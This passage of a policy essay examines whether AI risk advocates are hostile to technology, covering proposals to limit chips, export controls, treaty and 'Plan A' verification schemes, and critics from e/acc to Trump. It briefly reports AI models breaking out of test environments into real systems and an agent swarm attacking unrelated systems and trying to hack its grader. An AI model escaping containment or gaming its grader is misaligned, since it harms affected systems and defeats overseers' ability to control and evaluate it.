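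Branwen answered the objection that regulation would scatter the industry into many small factories by arguing that such factories are so inefficient that scattering would itself slow chip progress. He also disputed that sixty years of steady progress proved Moore's law unstoppable, since in all that time governments had subsidised it and nobody had seriously tried to slow it. But he would not argue that anyone should. He wrote that delaying economic growth kills people, and that the case for doing so would have to be much more solid than any he could make. He mentioned neo-Luddites only in passing, as other people who might like the idea.

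Readers on LessWrong mostly objected that limiting chips wouldn't work. They argued that any country that held back its chips would fall behind, and that other countries would see an opportunity. Branwen thought stopping Moore's law would be easier than stopping the spread of nuclear weapons, an effort that had gone better than experts once predicted. One reader replied that the nuclear treaty let the five existing nuclear powers keep their weapons, which gave them a reason to enforce it, whereas a treaty on chips would hurt every country that signed. Others doubted that slower chips were desirable, because people need computers to design drugs and track asteroids. Some readers mistook the essay for a defence of political violence, which was a different reputational problem from the one Byrnes feared. At least one left the site over it, and Branwen rewrote the opening to prevent the misunderstanding.

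Commenters in *Slowing Moore's Law* (gwern, 2013), a discussion on the programmers' forum Hacker News, were less patient, though nobody called Gwern Branwen a Luddite. The first doubted that emulated brains were dangerous at all. Another called it "crazy talk" to expect governments to noticeably harm their economies to avoid a small risk of an evil singularity. Branwen agreed, and said he cared more about how one could slow Moore's Law than about why.

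Academic reviewers of the field's ideas soon classed hardware limits as a form of relinquishment, along with outlawing AGI, and rejected all such proposals. They knew of no general-purpose technology that people had given up for good. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* examined the merits in more detail. He judged that faster hardware was probably bad for humanity's prospects because it would bring AI sooner, let less skilled teams build it by brute force, and make a sudden takeoff more likely. But he thought people could do little to change the pace of hardware progress and advised them to work on other things.

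The people who thought hardest about limiting computer hardware before 2015 set the idea aside because they expected it to fail. The anti-technology label may have discouraged others from thinking about it, but these texts contain no evidence of that. Sandberg's question comes closest, but it reads more naturally as a remark about incentives than about shame.

### What changed

In 2012, the image-recognition program that began the deep learning boom was trained in less than a week on two graphics cards made for video games. By outside estimates, GPT-4, released eleven years later, took more than ten million times as much computation. CNAS, a national security think tank in Washington, has charted training runs a thousand and a million times the size of GPT-4's, and judges that private companies could pay for growth on this scale without breakthroughs in chipmaking. Researchers still needed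 good ideas, but many of the best were ways of using more chips. Under these conditions, a limit on chips would directly restrain the leading developers. Shulman and Sandberg had no reason to assume this in 2010.

In October 2022 the US Commerce Department did what the programmers had called crazy when it restricted exports to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them, at a cost to some of America's most successful companies. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026), a law firm's guide to the latest rules, says the controls are meant to limit Chinese companies' access to the compute they need for frontier AI, for both military and civilian uses. The controls have since grown "in fits and starts."

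Officials also learned how hard it is to define which chips to restrict. Nvidia soon released a version of its A100 with slower connections between chips, which put it just below the limit, and a year later the department rewrote the limit.

Academic work followed in February 2024, when Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim and many co-authors, some of them at OpenAI, published a report on how governments could use compute to see who is building powerful AI, steer resources towards safer or more useful projects, and enforce rules. They discussed chip registries and switches for disabling chips remotely, and warned that clumsy controls could invade privacy and concentrate power. *AI researchers discuss risks and potential regulations*, an article on the computing site Tom's Hardware, summed up the 104-page report with a mock plea for chipmakers to stop making AI hardware faster, especially the kind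 that "our competitors and/or enemies can use".

The joke treated two aims as one. A country can limit competitors' chips to keep them behind while building faster ones at home, but a limit meant to prevent a catastrophe applies to its own chips too.

### One lever, two reasons

Yudkowsky's article in *Time* on 29 March 2023 tested how people would receive that second kind of limit. He asked governments to shut down the large clusters of AI chips, track every such chip sold, and cap the computation anyone may use for training, lowering the cap as algorithms improved. No country would be exempt. He wrote that if a country outside the agreement built a cluster, the others should be willing to destroy it with an airstrike.

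The next day, at a White House briefing, a Fox News reporter read out Yudkowsky's prediction that everyone on Earth would die, and people in the room laughed. Critics focused on the airstrike. That June, the investor Marc Andreessen said AI's opponents wanted extreme restrictions, up to and including strikes on data centres. Yudkowsky protested that he meant governments enforcing a treaty and was not encouraging anyone to commit violence. Less than six months before the briefing, the US government had cut China off from the same kind of chip, and the officials responsible were not ridiculed.

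Yudkowsky was asking for much more than the Commerce Department had done, so the two differed in more than their justification. He wanted an indefinite halt for everyone, including American companies, and he named military force as the last resort. A reader could object to any of these and still accept export controls. One critic of drastic measures against AI did so, calling some export controls and checks on customers justifiable while warning that harsher controls carry greater risks.

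Scott Alexander draws a closer comparison in *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* (2026). The Trump administration introduced chip rules in January 2026 as part of a plan to sell some chips to China. Chipmakers had to verify who their customers were, as banks do, and show that those customers verified theirs. They also had to vouch for their customers' physical security and send chips to an outside laboratory to confirm that they were no more powerful than reported. Alexander tries to follow news about chips and doesn't remember hearing about these rules. About six months later, AI risk advocates published a plan with similar controls, and several people called it Orwellian or a "global panopticon". None of them, as far as he knows, had commented on the January rules.

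Part of the explanation must be that the advocates' plan went further, and that a plan for the whole world attracts more readers than a Commerce Department notice. But the complaint was about surveillance, and the plan and the notice overlapped at least on customer checks.

*Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China* summarises Alexander's argument that some people who oppose safety rules because the rules might help China are similarly inconsistent, since they also support selling China chips. If the race were really their reason, he argues, they would worry about the chips first, because chip exports could shrink America's advantage in compute from thirtyfold to less than double, while safety rules would add perhaps 1 or 2 per cent to the cost of training.

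Invoking China does not protect every rule, however. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have created a worldwide, tiered licensing system for advanced chips and controlled the numerical weights of some trained models. American companies and allied governments protested, and that May the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. The Biden administration had also issued the 2022 controls, for much the same purpose, but more of the new rule's burden fell on friendly countries.

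### Where the proposals stand

Current US rules restrict the use of chips as well as their sale. Chinese companies could escape earlier controls by renting time on chips in other countries. In November 2026 the Commerce Department issued a rule to close this loophole. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, called it the first policy response to the scandal involving Nvidia's former chief executive, Jensen Huang. According to Morrison Foerster, an exporter anywhere in the world now needs a licence if it knows the chips will go into a data centre providing "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo.

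The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", or about 760 H100s, which score roughly 15,800 each. Operators must combine the totals for linked data centres that work as one. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand because buyers there might pass them on, though it exempts many American-owned customers. It formally removes most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including the controls on model weights. American policy now closely regulates who uses a chip and where, but does not require the systems trained on it to be safe.

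Checking the location of AI chips could help enforce both export controls and a treaty. Senator Tom Cotton's Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025 to stop smuggling, would require exported AI chips to have a way to confirm their location. One method relies on the fact that no signal can travel faster than light. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key and returns it. If the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 3,000 kilometres in total, so the chip is within 1,500 kilometres of the server. A customs officer could use this to find out whether a chip sold to Malaysia has gone to China, and a treaty inspector could use it to find out whether either superpower is hiding a data centre.

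The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which once planned to build friendly AI first, drafted such a treaty in 2025. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, about a twentieth of what outside researchers estimate GPT-4 took. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s would have to be kept in a facility that inspectors monitor. At the rate of work assumed earlier, 16 H100s would need about five years to reach 10²⁴ operations, so nobody could reach the training limit quickly with an unregistered cluster. The treaty would also prohibit research that leads towards superintelligence, though people could keep using existing AI systems.

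The plan that people called Orwellian is less severe. *AI 2040* describes this "Plan A", in which American and Chinese action delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The paper comes from the AI Futures Project, run by Daniel Kokotajlo, who had argued with Barten about postponement. Chip factories, chip buyers and data centres would register with governments and accept inspections, and owners would need permission to resell chips. Data centres that train AI would publish basic facts about their work and prove that they were running the code they claimed. Eventually either country could stop the chips remotely, so neither would have to trust the other.

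Some readers wanted to rely even more on hardware limits. One suggestion was to restrict the supply of chips heavily and let algorithms improve, which might gain 15 to 30 years. Another was for the United States, its allies and China to agree to dismantle advanced chipmaking. A counter-argument is that a secret project with 100,000 chips would have a far greater advantage in a world that had stopped making them.

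In his essays on pacing from the same year, Amodei calls for a limit on how fast AI improves itself. Plan A shows what a government might need to enforce such a limit on companies less willing than Amodei's to accept it.

### Inspectors, monopolists and better algorithms

Alexander answers the charge of surveillance by saying that governments inspect factories all the time. The United States requires Xanax manufacturers and pharmacies to register and undergo inspections, much as Plan A would regulate chips. The system annoys doctors and patients and sometimes causes shortages, but few people would call it a police state. Alexander guesses that Plan A would move chipmaking from about the 50th to the 95th percentile of American industries in how strictly they are regulated, and raise prices by a few per cent.

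Consumers worry more about how the limits might expand later. One of Alexander's readers, who runs old server hardware at home, fears that a fixed limit would eventually cover machines that individuals can afford. Others pointed out that graphics and AI rely on much the same mathematics, and that manufacturers will design chips to fall just under any threshold, as Nvidia had already done with the A100. Specialised AI chips are still much better for training than ordinary ones, and today it would take 5 to 10 per cent of all the phones and computers in the world to train one frontier model. But Plan A considers taxing or redesigning consumer chips if their production approaches twice its present level, which at current growth would happen in the mid-2030s. The readers were therefore right that the controls might spread to consumer hardware, though Alexander is also right that nobody would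 take away their laptops.

Concentration of power is a harder problem, because someone has to control the limits. After 2030, Plan A would forbid companies to train new open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. To compensate, developers would have to publish their research, and smaller countries would get a share of the compute. The planners expect this to produce, by 2035, about ten companies across three to six countries, each with at least a quarter of the leader's compute. Alexander doubts that governments would do both, since a less idealistic one could ban open models and skip the sharing.

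In the discussion *AI 2040 is it actually a deal*, a defender of the plan concedes that the two governments might start it and then switch to something more authoritarian, but asks whether the same isn't true of every other plan. Racing ahead also concentrates power, in whichever company or government wins. That is a fair reply to anyone who thinks the present course is the safe one, but it does not remove the particular danger of building a remote switch and trusting later governments with it.

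One objection to a cap on computation is that better algorithms will let developers do more with fewer chips. If, to use invented numbers, a dangerous system needed 100 times the permitted computation and researchers cut that requirement by two-thirds every year, the cap would fail after a little over four years. Yudkowsky proposed to keep lowering the cap, as other blueprints do. That works for a while, but each cut brings the limit closer to computers that ordinary people own, which strengthens the objection about surveillance.

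Limits on hardware could become much less effective once AI does its own research. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* models that situation with a fixed supply of compute. In its model, software accounts for about half of recent AI progress, so six years of software improvement in one year would equal three years of overall progress at the usual rate. It finds that AI could easily advance more than three times as fast as usual over a year, and possibly ten times, but not thirty without a new paradigm. Its authors warn against trusting the exact numbers. If the estimates are roughly right, AI progress would still speed up even if the number of chips were frozen at that stage.

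Supporters of caps can answer that researchers need chips for their experiments too. One defender of Plan A estimates that about 90 per cent of algorithmic progress depends on scale, and a deep cut in compute would slow that part. Forethought's model holds compute constant, so it does not show what a deep cut would do. Steven Byrnes, however, expects the crucial ideas to come from researchers who experiment with small models and publish what they find, after which tens of thousands of groups might be able to build superintelligence. If he is right, limits on chips would delay superintelligence much less, and governments would have to restrict the spread of knowledge, as Joy proposed in 2000. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute accepts this, and its treaty bans some research. Plan A instead requires developers to publish their research, on the theory that companies will invest less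 in discoveries they cannot keep to themselves.

### Why the idea became acceptable

Public fear of AI cannot have started the change, because the export controls came almost eight weeks before ChatGPT. Fear better explains the next step, after 2023, when people who expected superintelligence within a few years were willing to propose caps and treaties that would have seemed absurd for a danger expected in 2045.

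By 2022 the leading AI systems used much more computation than in 2012, which gave governments a reason to want control of chips, whatever they thought about catastrophe. This change made limits on hardware respectable, not new technical means. Branwen could already see in 2012 that a handful of companies made the best chips, and location checks became a serious proposal only after there were export controls for smugglers to evade.

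The justification for hardware limits and their sponsors changed at the same time, so it is hard to separate the effects of the two. Once national security officials were restricting chips, an academic could study the subject without seeming hostile to computers, and a company like OpenAI could let its staff help. Advocates also found better terms for the idea. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* describes Plan A as an arms control deal, "an old and simple idea". A decade earlier, reviewers had called hardware limits relinquishment, a term that associated them with Bill Joy. Kokotajlo has since explained the plan on a podcast from the University of Texas School of Law and Lawfare, a publication on law and national security.

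Some advocates changed their minds on the merits. *Chip production policy won't matter as much as you'd think*, a sceptical post on the effective altruists' forum, argued that such policy would come too late if AI arrived soon, and that if AI took longer, a country would win by making good use of it. Readers objected, in an exchange that was entirely about the policies' effects, and the author then added that export controls probably would matter, though chip production policy still would not.

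The fate of the AI Diffusion Rule suggests another explanation, that the survival of hardware limits depends on who pays for them. Controls on China lasted because foreign rivals bore much of the cost, though Nvidia also lost sales. The rule extended controls to the whole world and collapsed within months, even though it too was justified by competition with China. Hardware limits meant to prevent a catastrophe would cost American developers, chipmakers and investors heavily, and they have far more influence in Washington than Chinese companies do. They would have good reason to fight such limits even if nobody had ever called the idea Luddite.

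## Who calls AI risk advocates anti-technology now, and what is their case?

Some of the best-known critics of AI risk advocates are now investors and chipmakers, who would lose money if AI development slowed. Their financial interest is no reason to dismiss their case, and much of it would hold even if no advocate were a Luddite. Many of the critics' ideas come from a movement that started, partly as a joke, before ChatGPT.

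### Accelerationism from first principles

In May 2022 Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who founded an AI hardware company, announced "effective accelerationism" on Twitter under the pseudonym Beff Jezos. The name, usually shortened to e/acc, is a play on effective altruism, whose donors pay for much of the work on AI risk. In a conversation transcribed in diyhpl.us' *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca* (2023), Verdon recalled that effective altruism was popular and "we decided to troll them a bit". The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back* takes the movement more seriously, as an overdue corrective to years of gloom in Silicon Valley.

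*Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, an early statement of the movement's ideas, appeared in Jezos's newsletter that July. It begins with a theory in physics that matter tends to arrange itself to capture and disperse energy. The writers see life, intelligence and capitalism as increasingly effective ways of doing this, and want to speed the process up.

The writers' practical argument is that people in a free market will find the best uses of a new technology, and that heavy regulation will prevent them from doing so. They say a regulator sees only part of what is happening, relies on a model simple enough to put into words, and may be corrupt, while people in a market try many things at once and keep what works.

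They support this with the biologist Ronald Fisher's theorem that the average fitness of a population rises faster the more its members differ in fitness. Suppose half of an economy consists of firms growing at 2 per cent a year and the other half of firms growing at 10 per cent, so that the average is 6 per cent. As the faster firms gain a larger share, the average rises at a rate equal to the variance, which is 0.04 squared, or about 0.16 percentage points a year at first. If the firms grew at 5 and 7 per cent instead, the average would still start at 6 per cent but rise by only 0.01 points a year. Rules that make all firms behave alike would give up most of this improvement.

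However, variety helps only if the other members survive when one fails. A bankrupt firm makes room for better ones, but if a firm's AI killed everyone, the process would end. Fitness here also means success at multiplying, so an AI that displaced humanity would count as very fit.

The e/acc writers are fairly relaxed about that outcome. They say their movement, "in contrast to transhumanism", has no particular allegiance to biological life, and some expect intelligence to leave biology behind to reach the stars. One reader replied with a story about a doctor who won't treat a woman's cancer because the will of the universe is for her body to nourish younger organisms. The reader was objecting to inferring what people ought to want from what the universe favours, which physics cannot justify.

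Part of this dispute is therefore about whether humans should survive, and people on both sides can be equally keen on technology. The writers also warn against keeping civilisation in a "static equilibrium", but Bostrom called a permanent halt an existential disaster twenty years earlier.

### The people who die waiting

Marc Andreessen, a co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, brought these ideas to a much larger audience in October 2023 with "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto", which lists Jezos among the "patron saints" of techno-optimism. His main moral argument is that delaying AI will cause deaths. He expects AI to fix many common causes of death, from car crashes to pandemics. If people hold AI back, he considers the deaths it would have prevented "a form of murder".

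More made a similar argument against Joy in 2000, but whether a delay saves lives overall depends on how much it reduces the risk from AI. About 60 million people die each year. If AI will eventually prevent a third of those deaths, a year's delay would mean 20 million more deaths. With roughly 8 billion people alive, the delay would still save lives overall if it lowered the chance of AI killing everyone by more than a quarter of a percentage point. Someone who thinks that chance is 10 per cent, and that a year of safety work would remove a tenth of it, should want the delay. Someone who thinks the chance is one in a thousand should not, because removing it completely would save only 8 million lives on average. This calculation leaves out future generations, but it shows that two people who value the same lives can disagree about a delay without either disliking technology.

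Andreessen then went much further. He wrote that society had suffered a "mass demoralization campaign" for six decades, "against technology and against life". He said its names included existential risk, sustainability, the precautionary principle, tech ethics, trust and safety, and risk management. This is the purest recent form of the anti-technology charge, and it covers more people than the 2015 Luddite Award did.

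Even some sympathetic readers thought the list was a mistake. Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (2023) said that Andreessen would have made a powerful argument if he had stopped before the list. A Fortune columnist (2023) was "all for techno-optimism" but objected that risk management and ethics help people choose a route to Andreessen's future and need not stop them from getting there.

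### Thiel and the Antichrist

Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal and Palantir, agrees with AI risk advocates on more points than Andreessen does. He was one of the Singularity Institute's largest early donors. In a 2024 interview for the Hoover Institution, he argued that people should take the apocalyptic potential of nuclear weapons and AI seriously. But he is more afraid of the remedies that frightened people might accept.

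Thiel explained this fear in four private lectures in San Francisco in September and October 2025, which became public when *The Washington Post* reviewed recordings of them. In Christian tradition, the Antichrist is a deceiver who gains power over the world before the end of history. Thiel argued that a modern Antichrist would be someone who talks constantly about catastrophe, promises to prevent it, and uses the fear to gain power, rather than a mad scientist. SpaceDaily quotes him describing this figure as "a Luddite who wants to stop all science", someone like the climate activist Greta Thunberg or Eliezer Yudkowsky. According to Dawn, he also said that people who propose limits on technology threaten to bring about worldwide totalitarian rule.

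*Peter Thiel talks about the Antichrist*, a sympathetic account in the Christian magazine WORLD, describes people as so afraid of nuclear power, fossil fuels and AI that they may follow anyone who offers them "peace and safety".

Without the theology, this argument is close to the objection that Plan A would concentrate power. Thiel's evidence for the danger was thin. He pointed to tax treaties, financial surveillance and sanctions, and complained that it had become "quite difficult to hide one's money". These examples show that governments can build worldwide controls, but those controls have existed alongside democracy for decades.

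Thiel was also wrong about Yudkowsky, whose institute would ban some AI research but nothing close to all science. This mistake barely weakens his argument, because a world government would be just as dangerous if people who loved science had set it up. Fortune (2026) reports that he repeated the lectures near the Vatican in March 2026 and has co-written two essays on the subject for the religious journal *First Things*.

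### Who gains from the rules?

Other critics object that a large company can afford the lawyers and auditors a new rule requires, while a small competitor may not be able to. Garry Tan, who runs the startup incubator Y Combinator, makes this case for small firms, according to eNCA's *Doomers and boosters* (2026). In a June 2023 essay, Andreessen compared the campaign for AI rules to Prohibition, which Baptists supported because they thought alcohol was wicked and bootleggers supported because they sold it illegally. He thought the AI debate had both kinds of people and that the bootleggers tend to get what they want.

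David Sacks, an investor and former White House AI czar, used a version of this argument against Amodei's first essay on pacing. *Hey Dario* (Washington Free Beacon, 2026) quotes him telling the AI companies to slow down if they wanted to, but to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". In his view, they wanted to suspend antitrust law so they could form a cartel, and to replace product liability with a regulator's approval. He added that they had ordinary business reasons for caution, since they could face enormous legal claims if their models enabled a serious cyberattack, and customers prefer models that behave predictably.

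This is a good argument about damage that a court can price and a company can pay for, but it works less well for damage that would bankrupt the company or leave nobody to sue. It also doesn't help a company that would slow down only if its competitors did, which is the problem in Grace's game.

Jensen Huang, who then ran Nvidia, made a similar complaint in Paris in June 2025, when he said Amodei believed AI was so scary that only Anthropic should build it. By September 2026, Euronews' *Doomers vs boosters* had summarised Huang's opinion of Amodei's extinction warning as "nonsense". Dismissing Amodei as self-interested would mean dismissing Huang too, because a slowdown might leave Nvidia with unsold chips.

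President Trump drew the opposite conclusion about the same companies. *"I am the Hoax Buster," Trump says of AI safety fears* (Stan, 2026) quotes him asking when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would "drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy". If the rules would ruin these companies, they can hardly be a scheme to crush smaller rivals. Not all industry leaders want the rules, either. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's Greg Brockman helped provide the more than $100 million that launched Leading the Future, a political fund opposed to AI regulation.

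### China and the nuclear freeze

The Free Beacon also argued that Amodei's call for "global pacing" would mean giving up America's lead over China. It cited John Podhoretz, the editor of *Commentary*, who compared Amodei to Robert Oppenheimer. Oppenheimer told President Truman in 1945 that he had blood on his hands, and he wanted atomic energy under international control. Truman later called him a "crybaby scientist". The comparison is an accusation of weakness rather than of a general fear of technology, since Oppenheimer led the design of the atomic bomb.

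*Why AI Doomers Look to the Nuclear Freeze Movement* (Rothman, 2026), published in *National Review* on 1 December, compares campaigners for a freeze on AI development with the nuclear freeze movement of the late 1970s and 1980s, which the campaigners had taken as their model. That movement asked the United States and the Soviet Union to simultaneously stop testing, making and deploying nuclear weapons. Rothman recalled that the columnist Charles Krauthammer had called it "an idea of unmatched strategic vacuity". Critics at the time thought a freeze would preserve Soviet advantages and leave Moscow with little reason to negotiate reductions.

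The comparison to the nuclear freeze works better against a halt by the United States alone than against a mutual one. The United States is ahead of China in AI, so a mutual freeze would preserve its lead if both sides kept to it. The harder question is whether the United States could detect cheating, which was also a central question about the nuclear freeze. Either way, the argument is about strategy, and it applies equally to advocates who love technology.

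### September 2026

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he was resigning from Anthropic. He had spent three years as a researcher there and at OpenAI. He wrote that the two companies "are racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). That summer, both companies had disclosed that their models had broken out of test environments and gained access to real computer systems.

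Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). Four days after the resignation, Amodei published his call for pacing, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk supported it.

The backlash was quick. Tyler Johnston tried to find out who was behind it in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (Johnston, 2026), a study for the newsletter *Model Republic*. He used keyword searches and AI tools to collect more than 10,000 tweets and identify dozens of accounts that were promoting attacks on safety advocates. He then sorted the posts into nine lines of attack, including these:

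- Effective altruism is a "doomer cult".
- AI safety is a cause of the "woke left".
- METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, deserves suspicion.
- Existing liability law can do the work of regulation.

People had long made versions of these arguments, but use of all nine jumped immediately after Coxon resigned. Johnston traced much of the activity to an overlapping group of accounts with ties to the industry or the White House. These included the accounts of Andreessen Horowitz, Leading the Future and two other political groups, the White House itself, and *All-In*, a podcast that Sacks co-hosts. Johnston concluded that the critics' accusation of a paid influence campaign "fits the accusers just as much as it fits their targets".

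The study is good evidence that people with a stake in the outcome were very active in the backlash. It is weaker evidence of how much of the criticism came from them, because Johnston searched for accounts that promoted it, on a single platform, with keywords he had chosen. It also doesn't prove coordination. A resignation thread with 173 million views would lead everyone to post more about AI, and people who work together often agree without planning to.

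Johnston also takes a side, as the founder of the Midas Project, a watchdog group that criticises AI companies and that OpenAI had subpoenaed in 2025. He acknowledges that many well-funded groups promote warnings about AI. A similar map of their accounts might show just as many connections.

His earlier article, *Right-wing pundits suddenly hate an AI bill* (Johnston, 2026), had stronger evidence of coordination. He found suspicious similarities in wording between posts by over a dozen conservative influencers who opposed a bill to keep advanced AI chips out of China. Similar wording is harder to explain by chance than similar timing. The bill was meant to slow China down, so concern about the race with China cannot have been their reason for opposing it.

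### The "Hoax Buster"

Trump joined in with six social media posts on 14 September. He called himself "the Hoax Buster" and said that the idea of AI destroying the world was even wilder than "the Global Warming Scam" and the investigation into his campaign's links with Russia. RTL Today's *Truth Social posts* (2026) reports that he saw a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres, and thought the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. He accused Amodei of pretending to be a "perfect little angel". Vice President JD Vance and the Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, backed him.

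The same day, Huang, on stage at a technology conference in Los Angeles, took a call from Trump and put him on speakerphone. Trump assured the audience that "the robots will not be taking over". *I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026) describes this as the moment when Trump turned a complicated, years-long argument into the familiar language of hoaxes and traitors. Around the same time, the White House shared a post from a Pentagon account that called for "Americanism, not effective altruism".

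Some of Trump's claims had no visible support. Trump said Xi Jinping had promised not to obstruct AI in China but, according to Stan, gave no source. A day earlier, China's minister of state security had warned in an article that AI endangered the country's national security.

### Four accusations that people merge

Critics often make several accusations in the same breath, although they need different evidence.

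| Accusation | What it means | What counts against it |
|---|---|---|
| Hostility to technology | Advocates would resist progress whatever the danger | Many of them build AI, or once hoped to |
| Commercial self-interest | Companies use the warnings to win customers or protective rules | Some people lose money by giving them |
| Cult-like belief | No evidence could change the advocates' minds | Several have changed their minds in public |
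| Partisanship | AI safety is a project of the Left | Prominent Republicans also want rules |

Jacob Coxon is the clearest counterexample to the claim that AI risk advocates are motivated by money. He left Anthropic two months before his stock options would have vested, according to *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested* (Kanchwala, 2026). His case doesn't clear Anthropic of the same charge, since the company still sells AI while warning about it.

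The accusation about money also concerns donors. Zeff (2025), in *Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety advocates*, reports that Sacks and OpenAI's strategy chief, Jason Kwon, separately alleged that some advocates were serving themselves or billionaires behind the scenes. Sacks has complained of "propaganda money", most of which comes from effective altruists, according to Fortune (2025). The movement does depend on a few rich donors, and this helps explain which opinions get an office and a press team, but it doesn't show that those opinions are false.

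Evidence on partisanship is mixed. Sacks says that what he calls the "Doomer Industrial Complex" includes former Biden officials. The Washington Examiner's *Red-state AI regulation push has links to the Left* describes groups in Washington and San Francisco that used commissioned polls to promote safety bills in Republican states. But when Republicans in Congress tried to block states from regulating AI in 2025, Marjorie Taylor Greene, then one of Trump's best-known supporters, said she was "adamantly OPPOSED". Transformer's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety* describes similar resistance from Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator in Texas who also favoured light regulation.

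By September 2026, accusations about money, beliefs and party politics had become more prominent than accusations of hostility to technology. None of the four lines of attack listed above includes the charge that advocates oppose technology as such, and neither does Sacks's reply to Amodei. Trump came closer when he lumped the warnings together with opposition to data centres, but he was mainly alleging a conspiracy.

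Critics most likely changed how they describe AI risk advocates because the people giving the warnings had changed. Calling Amodei, Altman and Musk Luddites is not very convincing when they run companies that build AI. Gieryn observed that people describe an outsider differently depending on which rival they face, and something similar seems to have happened here. Critics still call easier targets Luddites, such as people who fear for their jobs.

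### Critics with nothing to sell

Johnston also found heavy posting by critics with no known ties to the industry, including the commentators Brian Roemmele and Mike Adams. The critics also included a few people on the left, such as Jim Stewartson, who dismiss fears about safety as industry hype. They argue that a company that calls its product dangerous is advertising how powerful it is. This is almost the reverse of the anti-technology charge, because it accuses the people giving warnings of promoting AI.

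The theory that the warnings are marketing is somewhat plausible. Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares to the public when the warnings peaked, and talk of superhuman machines may attract investors. But stocks fell as the alarm spread that September, which counts against the theory. It also can't explain warnings from academics and former employees with nothing to sell.

Yann LeCun's disagreement is more technical. He shared the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, with Hinton and Bengio, and has spent years calling their warnings overblown. He has worked in the industry himself, but his argument is about what AI systems can do and how people will design them, so whether he is right doesn't depend on anyone's motives.

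### The argument that needs the label

One common argument does depend on what sort of people the advocates are. The argument is that past predictions of disaster failed, so people should ignore this one. On 21 September Trump dismissed the latest warnings as coming from "the same people that said, 'We'll all be dead'", as Raw Story's *Trump scoffs at AI apocalypse warnings and vows to hit the gas* (2026) reported.

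How far that follows depends on how selective the people giving the warnings are. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that one new technology in ten is dangerous. A person who hates technology warns about 90 per cent of all inventions, whether or not they are safe, so after a warning the chance of danger is still 10 per cent. A more selective person warns about 90 per cent of the dangerous technologies but only 10 per cent of the safe ones. When this person warns about a technology, the chance that it is dangerous rises to 50 per cent. If AI risk advocates really were Luddites, their fear of AI would be poor evidence that AI is dangerous.

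Most of the early advocates welcomed most new technologies and worried about only a few. Trump's argument would be stronger if it cited past warnings about AI instead of the Luddites. In 2019, OpenAI held back the full version of its language model GPT-2 for fear that people would misuse it. It released the model nine months later, having seen no strong evidence of misuse. That is a fair reason to discount some predictions by AI developers, but GPT-2 was too weak to do much harm, so we can learn little from it about the systems of 2026.

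A critic could accept that every advocate loves technology and still argue that a slowdown would kill people, centralize control that a future tyrant could use, protect the biggest companies or give China the lead. Pointing to the advocates' credentials, as Russell and Tegmark did against ITIF, does not answer any of these arguments.

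## What do advocates reply, and do the replies hold up?

Russell defended people who study the dangers of AI by comparing them to engineers who work on containment. By 2026 many advocates wanted more than study, so they had to explain why someone who likes technology would want to slow or stop part of it. Most give one of four replies. They describe the benefits of AI before the risks, call superintelligence an exception to their general support for technology, ask which technologies should come first, or talk about human control instead of technology.

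### Cures first, then the brakes

Amodei begins his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (12 September 2026) with his hopes for AI. He thinks it could cure most major diseases in the next 5 to 10 years and create "a world of abundance and empowerment". His father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later, and he himself survived an early cancer that nobody could have treated fifty years ago. He then turns to the dangers, and to the critics who have accused Anthropic of hype, "doomerism" and trying to shape regulation for its own benefit.

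Amodei then asks AI companies, including his own, to improve their models more slowly, for two reasons. Since about that summer, AI had been advancing much faster because it was getting better at building its own successors. And in what he calls the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident, a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack the "grader" that scored them. The attack hurt nobody, but he feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

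His plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

1. Embedded evaluators. Outside experts, such as the staff of METR, get the same access as employees. They check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this step without waiting for anyone else.
2. Coordination among democracies. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Governments have to help, because some of these agreements would be legally difficult.
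3. Global coordination. The United States and other democracies seek agreements with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify that the other side complies.

In the sequel of 30 November, Amodei set out five principles for American legislation, ranging from risk assessments to pacing frontier AI development as a whole. He again opened with AI's benefits, recalling that he started out as a biologist and moved into AI in 2014 to speed up medical research.

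These openings support the later request to slow down. Someone who expects AI to cure most diseases within a decade gives up a lot by waiting, so his willingness to wait suggests that he takes the danger seriously. The openings also let him present developing AI more slowly as the safe way to get the cures.

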